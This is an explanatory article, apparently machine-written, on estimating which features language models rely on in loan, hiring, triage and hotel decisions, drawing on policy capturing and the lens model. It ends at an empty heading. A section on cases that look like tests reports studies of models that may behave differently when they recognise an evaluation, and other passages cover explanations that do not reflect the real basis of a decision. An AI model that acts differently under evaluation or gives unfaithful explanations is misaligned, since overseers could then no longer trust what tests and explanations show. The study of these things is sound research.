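# Measuring what language models rely on across many decisions

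## What reliance on a feature is, and why one correct answer does not show it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. When the prompt describes a loan applicant, the reply can be "approve" or "refuse"; when it describes two patients, the reply can name the one a doctor should see first. The description may include a dozen facts, and the reply may depend heavily on one, slightly on another and not at all on the rest. A bank or hospital that plans to use the model needs to know which facts affect its replies. Researchers find out by collecting the model's decisions on many related cases and estimating which facts the decisions depend on. Psychologists developed the basic method from the 1950s onwards in studies of clinicians and managers.

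### The terms, with a loan model as the example

A bank might send its loan applications to a language model. Each application gives the size of the loan and the applicant's income, postcode, age and length of employment. Each of these is a *feature*, a describable fact about a case that a decision could depend on. The order in which the prompt lists these facts is also a feature, because the decision could depend on it even if the bank doesn't want it to. A *domain* is a set of decisions that share a question and a list of features. Here the question is whether to approve the applicant, and the domain is all the applications that raise this question and have the same fields.

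A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its decisions change, over a stated set of cases, when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The definition includes the set of cases because reliance can differ between groups. A model might ignore postcode for salaried applicants but use it for self-employed ones, and a test on salaried applicants alone would then show no reliance on postcode.

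Researchers cannot observe reliance directly, so they use the model's decisions to estimate the size and direction of a feature's influence. This estimate is called a *measured weight*. In the simplest case, it is a regression coefficient. The raw coefficient is the expected change in the rating for a one-unit change in the feature. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, a paper on human raters, recommends the raw coefficient because, unlike other indices of importance, it does not shift when the features become more or less correlated in the test cases.

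A *stated weight* is the importance a model's output assigns to a feature. It may be a number ("income: 70 out of 100"), a rank, or a mention in an explanation. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names the features that influenced the decision. An explanation can give sound reasons for a lending decision and still be unfaithful if the decision depended on something else.

### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

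Suppose that 100 people apply, that income is the right criterion for approval, and that the model decides by postcode alone.

| Income | Postcode | Applicants | Right decision | Decision by postcode alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Affluent | 45 | Approve | Approve |
| Low | Not affluent | 45 | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Not affluent | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low | Affluent | 5 | Refuse | Approve |

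The model is right about 90 applicants out of 100, but it does not rely at all on income, the criterion that should determine its decision. Changing an applicant's income would never alter the decision, while changing their postcode always would.

A tester who sees only correct answers learns very slowly which feature the model relies on. Suppose the tester believes that the model follows one of two fixed rules, income or postcode, and draws applicants at random from a population with the proportions in the table. The income rule is always right and the postcode rule is right with probability 0.9, so each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the income rule by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ten correct answers in a row multiply them by (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. If the tester started with even odds, the postcode rule still has roughly a one in four chance of being the true one after those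 ten answers. It takes 29 correct answers in a row for the odds in favour of the income rule to exceed 20 to 1.

Even that modest gain comes entirely from the chance that a randomly drawn applicant is one of the conflicting cases. Once the tester sees that an applicant has a high income and an affluent postcode, an approval doesn't help show which rule the model uses, because both rules approve. About 35% of ten-applicant tests (0.9¹⁰) contain no conflicting case, and a perfect score on one of those can't distinguish the rules.

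The two rules give opposite answers for an applicant with a high income and a poor postcode. If the model always follows its rule, one decision about this applicant eliminates the other rule, which decisions about ten ordinary applicants cannot do. If the model departs from its rule once in twenty decisions, that decision gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the rule it matches. A second conflicting case that favors the same rule raises the odds to 361 to 1, provided the departures are independent.

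A single decision leaves open which feature the model used, and it is also weak evidence of how strongly that feature counts. Suppose two models add up points and approve at three or more. Both give three points for a high income, but one gives one point for an affluent postcode and the other gives two. They decide identically on all 100 applicants in the table, including the ten conflicting cases. Suppose both models also give one point for long employment. An applicant with a low income, an affluent postcode and long employment then gets two points from the first model, which refuses, and three from the second, which approves. The difference in postcode weight affects the decision only in such cases, where other features have brought the applicant close to the threshold. The example also shows why the phrase "over a stated set of cases" matters. In the second model, changing the postcode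 flips the decision only for low-income applicants with long employment, so postcode decides 20% of the cases if 20 applicants in 100 belong to that group, and none if the test set contains no such applicants.

A decision on one applicant also does not show that the model will rely on the same feature for the next. A model could rely on income for large loans and postcode for small ones. Testing it on a large loan where income and postcode favour different decisions would then show what it relies on for large loans, but mislead the tester about small ones. The decision could also be a slip that the model would not repeat if given the same prompt again.

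As in the example, real language models can have similar accuracy but different policies. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested five language models on a balanced set of German credit cases. The models' accuracy ranged from 44% to 54%, while their approval rates ranged from 5.5% to 68%.

### Why asking the model does not close the gap

Asking a model to explain its decision does not show which feature it relied on, because the explanation is another output from the same model and could give a plausible reason for lending whichever feature determined the decision. For example, a model might approve an applicant with a high income and an affluent postcode, and write, "The applicant's income comfortably covers the repayments." It could have written this even if it had relied on the postcode, since the income is high and explanations of loan approvals ordinarily mention income.

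To check the sentence, someone has to know what the model would have decided if the income had been low and everything else the same. A single case does not contain that information, however long the explanation is. An explanation that names the postcode admits more, but the tester still does not know whether the postcode tipped a close case or would have overridden anything else, or how the model decides in the rest of the domain. The explanation may still be exactly right, but it would take other decisions to show that.

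### Inferring weights from many judgements

Psychologists first met this problem with people, who also give good answers for reasons they may describe badly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that an organism has to use cues to judge things it cannot observe directly, and that these cues are individually unreliable and often correlated with each other. His *lens model* places the cues between the true state of affairs and the judgement, and describes how they relate to each. In the bank example, the true state is whether the applicant deserves the loan, the cues are income and postcode, and the judgement is the language model's decision.

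Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, carried the lens model over from perception to professional judgement in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe one of the studies on which he drew. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the researcher had the patients' IQ scores to compare. He fitted one regression equation that predicted the IQ scores from four cues in the inkblot responses, and then a separate equation for each clinician that predicted the clinician's estimates from the same four cues. The form of such an equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) give it in *Determinants of linear judgment*, is

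$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

where $Y_s$ is the person's judgement, the $X_j$ are the $k$ cues, each $\beta_{s,j}$ is the weight that the person gives to cue $j$, and $\varepsilon_s$ is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The equations exposed differences that the clinicians' scores alone would have hidden: some relied on cues that had no bearing on IQ, and others neglected cues that did. They also predicted well. Hammond fitted each clinician's equation on 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39, and the median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85.

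In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues turned the picture into a formula, the *lens model equation*, which Dhami and Mumpower give in the simplified version that Tucker published in the same year:

$$r_a = R_s R_e\,G + C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

Here $r_a$, the achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. $R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well such a sum predicts the judgements. $G$ is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, and $C$ measures any agreement that the weighted sums do not account for.

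In the loan example, the correct answer depends only on income and the model follows only postcode, both without error, so $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 1 and the second term is zero. That leaves $G$, which is the correlation between income and postcode among the 100 applicants. Half the applicants have each feature, and the two features agree for 90 applicants and disagree for 10, so the correlation is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. The model therefore scores an achievement of 0.8 with all its weight on the wrong feature. Karelaia and Hogarth noted that a judge can reach a high $G$ with the wrong weights when the cues are strongly correlated. A good match between a judge's predictions and the right ones is therefore weak evidence that the judge's weights are right.

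The method's other origin is more practical. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers at the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximise the total benefit to the service. According to Joe Ward, one of the researchers, everybody told them that nobody knew the benefit of putting a given person in a given job. But counsellors were making these assignments every day, and presumably had reasons for them. So the group fitted regressions to the counsellors' decisions and planned to use the predicted values in place of the unknown benefits. They called this *policy capturing*, a policy being the set of weights by which a person decides. Ward's account appears in *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), a collection of messages compiled by the Brunswik Society.

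Researchers disagree about whether policy capturing grew out of the lens model. Dhami and Mumpower treat Hammond's 1955 work as the precursor of policy capturing. Tom Stewart, in a 1998 message reprinted by the Brunswik Society, insists that policy capturing is plain regression applied to judgements and owes nothing to the lens model. Policy capturing needs only the judge's decisions and gives the judge's weights. The full lens model also needs a record of the correct answers, which makes it possible to compare the judge's weights with those that would have predicted the answers best.

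In *Managerial salary-raise decisions*, Peter Sherer, Donald Schwab and Herbert Heneman (1987) used policy capturing to study how supervisors at a private hospital decide pay rises. They gave the supervisors descriptions of employees and asked what rise each should get. The employees differed in performance (average or superior), consistency of performance, current salary (low, medium or high), and whether they had an offer from another employer. If a supervisor recommends a large rise for a superior performer with a low salary and an outside offer, that single recommendation doesn't show which of those facts the supervisor relied on. Recommendations for many employees with different combinations of facts can show this, because they vary with some facts and stay the same when others change. The supervisors differed appreciably in which facts affected their recommendations.

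Later pay studies complicate that last finding. Deshpande and Joseph (1994), in *Variation in Compensation Decisions by Managers*, analysed 32 decisions from each of 97 managers and attributed a major part of the variation between managers to sampling error and unreliability in the judgements. But Viswesvaran and Barrick (1992), in *Decision-Making Effects on Compensation Surveys*, could not attribute the differences in policy among compensation specialists to statistical artefacts. Either way, estimated weights contain error, so the real difference between two judges may be smaller than the difference between their estimated weights.

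The pay studies agree more closely on self-knowledge. The managers' rankings of the factors corresponded poorly with the ranking of their regression weights, and the specialists, most of whom relied heavily on two cues, could not accurately estimate their own policies. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, count this as a main reason for using policy capturing, since people often decide without full awareness of how they do it. But Dhami and Mumpower report experiments by Reilly and Doherty in which people were quite successful at picking out their own policy from a set of other people's. Some of the failure may therefore come from having to put weights into words or numbers, and a poor stated weight does not by itself show that the person has no insight.

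### Three comparisons to keep apart

Once a researcher has measured weights for a model, there are three different things to hold them against.

Comparing these weights with the *correct* weights shows whether the reliance is warranted. In the loan example, the correct weights are all on income by stipulation. The inkblot researcher could derive them from IQ scores. Often there is nothing to derive them from, and some questions have no definitive right answer. In another of the early studies that Hammond used, clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but there was no record of the outcomes. He could only compare one judge's equation with another's, and two judges who agree may be making the same mistake.

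Comparing a model's reliance with its *stated* weights tests whether its explanations are faithful, which is separate from whether the reliance is warranted. If a loan model decides by postcode and its explanations name the postcode, the explanations are faithful, but the model relies on the wrong thing and its decisions need to change. If another model decides by income but its explanations credit length of employment, it relies on the right thing and only its explanations need to change.

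The comparison with the model's *internal computation* is the hardest to make, because the weights come from inputs and outputs alone. Two models could both decide by postcode, one by matching it against a list of favoured districts and the other by using it to estimate the applicant's wealth. If the favoured districts are the ones with high estimates, the two models give the same decision on every application, and any regression assigns them the same weights. Hammond came to a similar caution. In 1964 he and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical with multiple regression "both in function and in content", but in 1996 he listed his overemphasis on regression among his sins.

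## Choosing the decisions and features to test

Measured weights come from a model's decisions alone, so they describe only the cases the tester chose to present. If every applicant in a test has a long employment history, no analysis will recover how much weight the model gives it. Before sending the first application, a bank that wants to measure its loan model therefore has to decide what to ask, which features to vary and how far, where to get the cases, and how many decisions to collect.

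### The question

The weight a model gives each feature can change with the form of the question. A bank could ask the model to approve or refuse one application, rate it from 1 to 5, or rank four applications. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 language models on requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using the claimants' names to signal race and gender. The models slightly favoured ethnic minority claimants when they rated one request at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with five models and did not find it, although only its hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in *FairFund-Bench*. The reversal may be specific to charitable appeals. Even so, a bank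 that will use rankings should test rankings, with the same wording as the working system.

The question also has to be one where a feature could plausibly change the model's answer. If a model approves 98% of applicants and half of them live in affluent postcodes, the approval rates of the two halves can differ by at most 4 points, however much the model relies on postcode. Testing larger loans or weaker applicants would bring the approval rate closer to 50%, where reliance is easiest to see.

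### The features and their levels

The list of features starts with the fields in the file, but it should include some that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options. It can also include a feature irrelevant to the question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) had models choose between two drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Two control versions replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. In a regression fitted to the choices, the irrelevant attribute contributed most in only 1.6% and 1.1% of cases. A much higher figure would have meant either that the models relied on packaging or that the regression was fitting noise, either of which would have cast doubt on the other results.

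Each feature then needs levels, and their spacing affects which feature looks important. Suppose a loan model adds one point for every £10,000 of income and two points for an affluent postcode. In a test that compares incomes of £30,000 and £40,000, postcode has twice the effect of income. If the test instead compares £20,000 and £80,000, income has three times the effect of postcode in the same model. The levels should therefore cover the range found among real applicants, and a numerical feature needs at least three of them, because two cannot show whether its effect flattens out.

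Researchers must also choose words to represent some levels. They often signal race through names, but any one name has other associations, such as social class. Lukk used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 and found that leaving out any one of them changed no main estimate by more than 0.02 standard deviations. A bank testing the effect of postcode should use several affluent postcodes, in case the model responds to something particular about one of them.

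### Randomised cases and natural cases

The bank already has thousands of real applications and could simply send those. But real features come in bundles. In the loan example, income and postcode correlate at 0.8, and a regression can only separate them by comparing applicants who have the same income and different postcodes. Few such applicants exist, since 90% of those with high incomes live in affluent postcodes. The variance of postcode is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across all applicants, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among applicants with the same income. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated postcode weight is therefore 0.25/0.09, or 2.8, times what it would be if the two features were independent. The general formula for this factor is

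$$\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict, here 0.8² = 0.64. The bank would need 2.8 times as many applications to recover the lost precision.

Adding more applications doesn't correct for influences missing from the list of features. If applicants from affluent postcodes also write more polished covering letters, and the model responds to polish but polish isn't on the list, the regression will add the effect of the letters to the weight on postcode.

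Randomising deals with both problems. If the tester draws income and postcode independently, half the applicants have conflicting features instead of a tenth, and nothing else in the file varies systematically with postcode. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) independently randomised each hotel's price, guest rating, list position and five other features.

However, independent draws can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. A model may treat such a file as a mistake or a fraud, and its decision is then weak evidence of how it treats ordinary applicants. The tester can leave out impossible combinations, as *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) recommends for market research that uses language models in place of customers. This is usually worth doing, although it brings back some of the correlation. Suppose the ages are 22,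 40 and 60 and the lengths of employment are 1, 10 and 30 years. Three of the nine combinations would have the applicant start work before the age of 16. If the other six appear equally often, the levels of age and employment correlate at 0.5, and the variance of each weight rises by a third.

Even when each randomised case is plausible, half the low-income applicants in the set live in affluent postcodes, which will never be true of the bank's real applicants. Average reliance depends on the mix of cases, and natural cases have the same mix the bank sees.

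Many researchers now combine the two approaches. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, invented pairs of candidates, differing only in name, for about 6,000 real job postings. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a test of 210 résumés, made by changing the qualifications in baseline résumés, against 14 job descriptions. Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand and matched their length and typical content to 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off as one between scale, control and realism. These mixed designs put a controlled change into realistic surroundings, but they measure only the effect of what the researcher changed. Gao and colleagues' pairs, for example, can show the effect of a name but not of a degree. To measure all the weights, it is probably best to estimate them from randomised applications and then check that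 they predict the model's decisions on real ones.

### Turning free text into features

Natural cases are often written in prose, which someone has to convert into features. Besides their credit study, Weller and Barkett analysed 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, code each case on 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a problem with delay or with access to counsel. The model followed the researchers' codebook, which defined each feature based on the court's case law.

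Errors in coding distort the weights. Suppose half the files have a feature, and the coder misses it in 10% of those files and wrongly records it in 10% of the others. Then 90% of the files coded as having the feature really have it, and so do 10% of the files coded as lacking it. The estimated effect is therefore 16 points when the true effect is 20. Some of the 4-point difference may be wrongly attributed to a correlated feature that the coder read more accurately.

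Usually, a second coder, ideally a person, checks the coding by coding a sample of files without seeing the first coder's answers or the decisions. Raw agreement can make the coding of rare features look more reliable than it is. Two coders who each mark a random 10% of files as having a feature will agree on 82% of all files by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders each mark 10% of files and agree on 90% of all files, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

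The coder should also not be one of the models under test. Weller and Barkett compared ten models with the court, and GPT-5.4-mini's weights came closest, with a similarity of 0.844 on a scale from −1 to 1. But GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cases, so the court's measured weights depended on its reading of them, which could have given it an advantage. The effect was probably small, because Grok 4.1 Fast reached 0.842 without having coded the cases.

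### Options that teach little, and the order of options

When a model chooses between two drugs, some pairs are nearly useless for measuring how it weighs their attributes. If one drug is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on one, it *dominates* the other. Any model that prefers more of each attribute will choose it, whether it puts most weight on safety or on durability. Four attributes at three levels give 81 possible drugs and 3,240 pairs. One drug dominates the other in 1,215 of those pairs, so more than a third of a random sample would probably be dominated pairs. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each drug was better on something. In those pairs, a drug that is better on efficacy must be worse on another attribute, so the differences between the options correlate weakly and negatively, at about −0.19 if the remaining pairs are equally likely. A few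 dominated pairs are still worth including as a check, because a model that picks the worse drug has probably misread the options.

The order in which candidates are listed also matters. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049, although the data could not establish that the effect of position was larger. If applicants from affluent postcodes were always listed first, the estimated weight for postcode would include the advantage of being first.

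*Counterbalancing* prevents this by placing each option in each position equally often. With two options, the tester shows both orders. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports a test that ran each comparison of two résumés twice, swapping their positions the second time, and averaged the results. Freedman and Toni used four prompts per problem, combining two attribute orders with both ways of assigning the labels A and B. Four options have 24 possible orders, but a set of four orders, called a Latin square, is enough to put every option in every position once.

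Averaging over positions cancels out position bias but also hides it. A model that always picks the first résumé will choose each candidate half the time across both orders, as will a model that rates the two equally. The tester should therefore also record position as a feature and report its weight.

Counterbalancing can also fail unnoticed. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, and one rewording seemed to lower the ratings of candidates with Black names by 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But their schedule had paired each application with only some of the names. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black names had already averaged 2.96, and those that now carried White names 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the difference fell to 0.01. Tabulating every feature against every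 other before sending any requests would catch such a mistake.

### How many decisions to collect

To compare two conditions, such as affluent and poor postcodes, the number of independent decisions needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the approval rate and $\delta$ is the smallest change worth detecting. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that a test of this size would detect a real change of $\delta$ four times out of five. For a 5-point change around a 50% approval rate, $n$ is about 1,570. A 2-point change takes about 9,800. In a randomised design, the same decisions serve for every feature, so 3,140 applications can test postcode, employment and any other two-level feature at once.

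The formula assumes independent decisions, and asking the same prompt again does not provide them. If answers to one prompt correlate at $\rho$, then $m$ answers are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three answers with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 3/2.4, or 1.25. A tester who asks everything three times needs 1,256 prompts and 3,768 answers to match 1,570 different prompts asked once, and no number of repeats would make one prompt worth more than 1/0.7, or 1.43, independent answers. The real correlation is often higher. When Baig and colleagues put 108 hotel choices to 11 models five times each, eight of the models gave the same answer every time. Repeating a small subset like this is enough to find out how noisy a model is, and the rest of the budget should go on new cases.

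Cases built from the same source should not be counted as independent. Freedman and Toni fitted their regression to 4,800 answers for each model and theme, but these came from 400 problems, each presented in four arrangements, with three answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues made four pairs of candidates for each job posting and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings rather than single pairs.

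Pairing can greatly reduce the number of candidates a test needs, because most of what makes one candidate stronger than another cancels out within a pair. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two members of a pair different answers in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. With so few pairs getting different answers, about 1,130 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-point gap, compared with 9,800 unrelated candidates in each group.

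A result of "no effect" means little without a power calculation. Vohra and Ravikiran's original hiring rankings had 80% power only for differences of 0.251 positions or more, but the effect in dispute was 0.067. They then collected 12,000 more candidate placements, which lowered the threshold to 0.074 and let them rule out a penalty of the disputed size. Baig and colleagues simulated their design before running it and found that 3,024 choices per model would detect effects of about 2 to 3 points for single features, but that the interaction between guest rating and number of reviews would have to be about 5 points to be detected. Testing whether one feature changes the weight on another therefore requires a larger test.

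### Hiring decisions in bare and realistic settings

Even a well-designed test measures reliance in only one setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much the setting can matter. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed only the name and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and they averaged the results over the four. In the simple setting, the gaps between Black and White candidates were about 2 points or less. The realistic setting added the job's location, a company's name and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page.

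With material from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from almost no gap to between 6 and 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's page, which the researchers suspected was responsible, left gaps of similar size. When the three commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

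Part of the change could reflect the shortage of room described earlier. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. If a name shifted the log-odds of acceptance by the same amount in both settings, a shift that produced an 11-point gap around 40% would produce a gap of about 5 points around 87%. The observed gap in the simple setting was 2 points. On this rough calculation, the lower acceptance rate explains much of the growth, but the added context also seems to have increased Mistral's reliance on the name. The averages over four warnings may also be less certain than they look, because the formula for their margins of error treats the four runs as independent, but all four used the same résumés. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the true margins would be twice as wide.

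Later hiring tests found smaller gaps. Among the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models and found no racial or gender difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons. These studies changed both the models and the prompts, so they can't show whether newer models rely less on names or whether adding Meta's careers page to the prompt would bring the gap back. A bank can avoid this uncertainty by testing its own system with the full prompt it will use, including its lending policy and any text about the company.

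### Cases that look like tests

A model might decide differently when a test of discrimination is obvious, as it is with two résumés that are identical except for the name. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among several claimants. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests differed only in the claimants' names, and $121 when the requests also described different situations, which disguised the comparison.

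Vohra and Ravikiran let models give applications equal ranks, and the models did so every time the applications differed only in a name. They did the same in the controls, where the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The controls suggest a simpler explanation than models hiding their preferences when they recognise a test: the candidates were equal in every relevant way, so equal ranks were the obvious answer whether or not the models recognised a test. Recognition could still play a part, because when asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of comparison as tests of fairness or bias. The study therefore has no kind of comparison in which the candidates are equal and the test goes unnoticed.

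Even measuring recognition takes care, because a list of possible answers can greatly inflate it. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness" as one of five possible purposes, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons that involved no racial difference. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised comparisons a test of fairness.

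Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, changed the wording of prompts instead of the cases. They measured which pronouns six open models used for a person with a given physical attribute, and compared plain prompts with prompts that mentioned gender or contained test-like instructions. On a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change, the models' pronouns typically shifted by about 0.5, mostly from "he" towards "they". But some of the rewording also changed the task, which could change a model's answers even if it didn't recognize a test. For example, one plain prompt asked for the word that comes to mind, while its gendered version asked for a "gendered pronoun".

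*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence that models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. For each of six models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would score the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. This does not show that the models' decisions depend on the difference. To find out, a bank could send a model the same applications twice, once in its ordinary format and once with a sentence saying that they are part of an evaluation, and measure the weight of that sentence as it would for any other feature.

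## Estimating weights from many choices

Hammond's equations predicted a number, the IQ that a clinician estimated. A language model that picks one of two drugs produces only a choice, so researchers fit an equation for the probability of that choice, usually with *logistic regression*. The coefficients are the measured weights.

### A regression for paired choices

Take a model that chooses between drugs A and B, each of which has low, medium or high safety and low, medium or high efficacy. The regression that Freedman and Toni fitted to choices like these, with four attributes instead of two, is

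$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = b_0 + \sum_f b_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses A, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These log-odds are 0 when the two drugs are equally likely to be chosen, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. For each feature $f$, $d_f$ is A's level minus B's. Levels are coded as −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high, so $d_f$ ranges from −2 to 2. The weight $b_f$ is how much one extra level for A adds to the log-odds, and $\sum_f$ sums $b_f d_f$ over all features.

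The intercept $b_0$ is the log-odds of choosing A when the drugs are equal on everything. It is zero if the model has no preference for the label A or for the option listed first, but many models have such a preference. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted a similar regression to choices between hotel rooms and found a built-in preference between options A and B in every model. If the tester shows each pair in both orders, the intercept absorbs any constant preference of this kind, and the other weights are unaffected.

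*Maximum likelihood* estimation searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose it gives weights of 1.2 for safety and 0.8 for efficacy, with an intercept of zero. If A is one level safer and B is one level more effective, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of choosing A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.60$. If B is instead two levels more effective, the log-odds are 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, and the probability falls to about 0.40.

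Each product $b_f d_f$ is a feature's contribution to that choice. Freedman and Toni define the *main driver* as the feature that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. When B is two levels more effective, the regression predicts B, and efficacy is the main driver because it contributes 1.6 towards B. Safety has the larger weight over the domain, but here it contributes only 1.2 towards the other drug. If the two drugs are equal on a feature, that feature contributes nothing, so it can't be the main driver however large its weight.

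The model would still choose A in this pair four times out of ten. Efficacy would then be a strange explanation, since it favours the drug the model rejected. For some analyses, Freedman and Toni therefore used the largest contribution towards the option the model chose, which here would be safety. The main driver is also unreliable when two contributions are close. If A were one level better on both safety and a third feature with a weight of 1.1, safety would be the main driver by only 0.1, and a small error in either weight could reverse the order.

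The same idea extends to more than two options. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), a study of how models pick software tools from their descriptions, used a *conditional logit*, which for several features has the form

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_f b_f x_{if} + g_i\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\sum_f b_f x_{jf} + g_j\right)}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the level of option $i$ on feature $f$ and $g_i$ is the advantage of being listed in position $i$. Every option gets a score from its features and its position, and its probability is its share of the exponentiated scores. With two options, this reduces to the regression above.

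### Weights and randomness

Suppose a tester measures weights of 1.2 for safety and 0.8 for efficacy in one model, and 2.4 and 1.6 in another. One extra level of safety raises the probability of choosing an option from 0.5 to 0.77 in the first model and to 0.92 in the second. But both weights are twice as large in the second model, so the ratio between them is 1.5 in each. The models may have the same priorities and differ only in how consistently they act on them.

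The regression can't distinguish these possibilities. It treats each choice as the result of a weighted sum plus a random part, and it measures the sum only relative to the typical size of the random part. In the notation of Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, the data identify only the product $\mu\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is a weight and the scale $\mu$ grows as the random part shrinks.

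In a language model, the tester controls part of this scale through a setting called the *temperature*. The model scores each possible next word or symbol, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this has the same mathematical form as a logit model of choice, with temperature as the scale of the randomness. If a model answers with a single letter, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every coefficient, although the model's scores for the options don't change. The two sets of weights in the example could come from one model tested at two temperatures.

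Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make models comparable either. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels at temperature zero, where a model always gives its highest-scoring answer. The coefficients on the logarithm of price still ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Without sampling, the remaining scatter in a model's choices comes from whatever the regression leaves out, such as an unlisted feature or a response to price that doesn't follow the assumed curve. A large coefficient therefore partly reflects how well the regression fits a model's choices. In *PriceBench*, models with large weights on price also tended to have large weights on guest reviews (correlation 0.55).

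A weighted sum may predict every choice correctly. Doubling all the weights then always makes the observed choices more probable, so no finite weights fit best. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* marks these cases as having no estimate. A tester who overlooks the problem may report whatever huge weights the software had reached when it stopped searching. The usual remedy is a penalty on very large weights.

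Comparing ratios of weights avoids the problem of scale, because a change in scale multiplies both weights by the same amount. Kireyev divided each model's weight on the review score by its weight on the logarithm of price, then multiplied by $250, a typical nightly rate, to express one point of review score in dollars. This dollar value was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Across 20 models, it ranged from $68 to $1,071 and had almost no correlation with how consistently the models chose.

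These dollar figures are exchange rates for small changes. Because the regression uses the logarithm of price, GPT-5.4's weights imply that one full point would offset a price increase of about $134, from $250 to $384. The difference between the small-change rate and the full-point amount is far larger for models with high figures. A ratio also becomes unstable when the weight in its denominator is close to zero, and it can depend heavily on the question. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason in writing before answering, its figure fell from $1,020 to $147.

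### Average effects and importance shares

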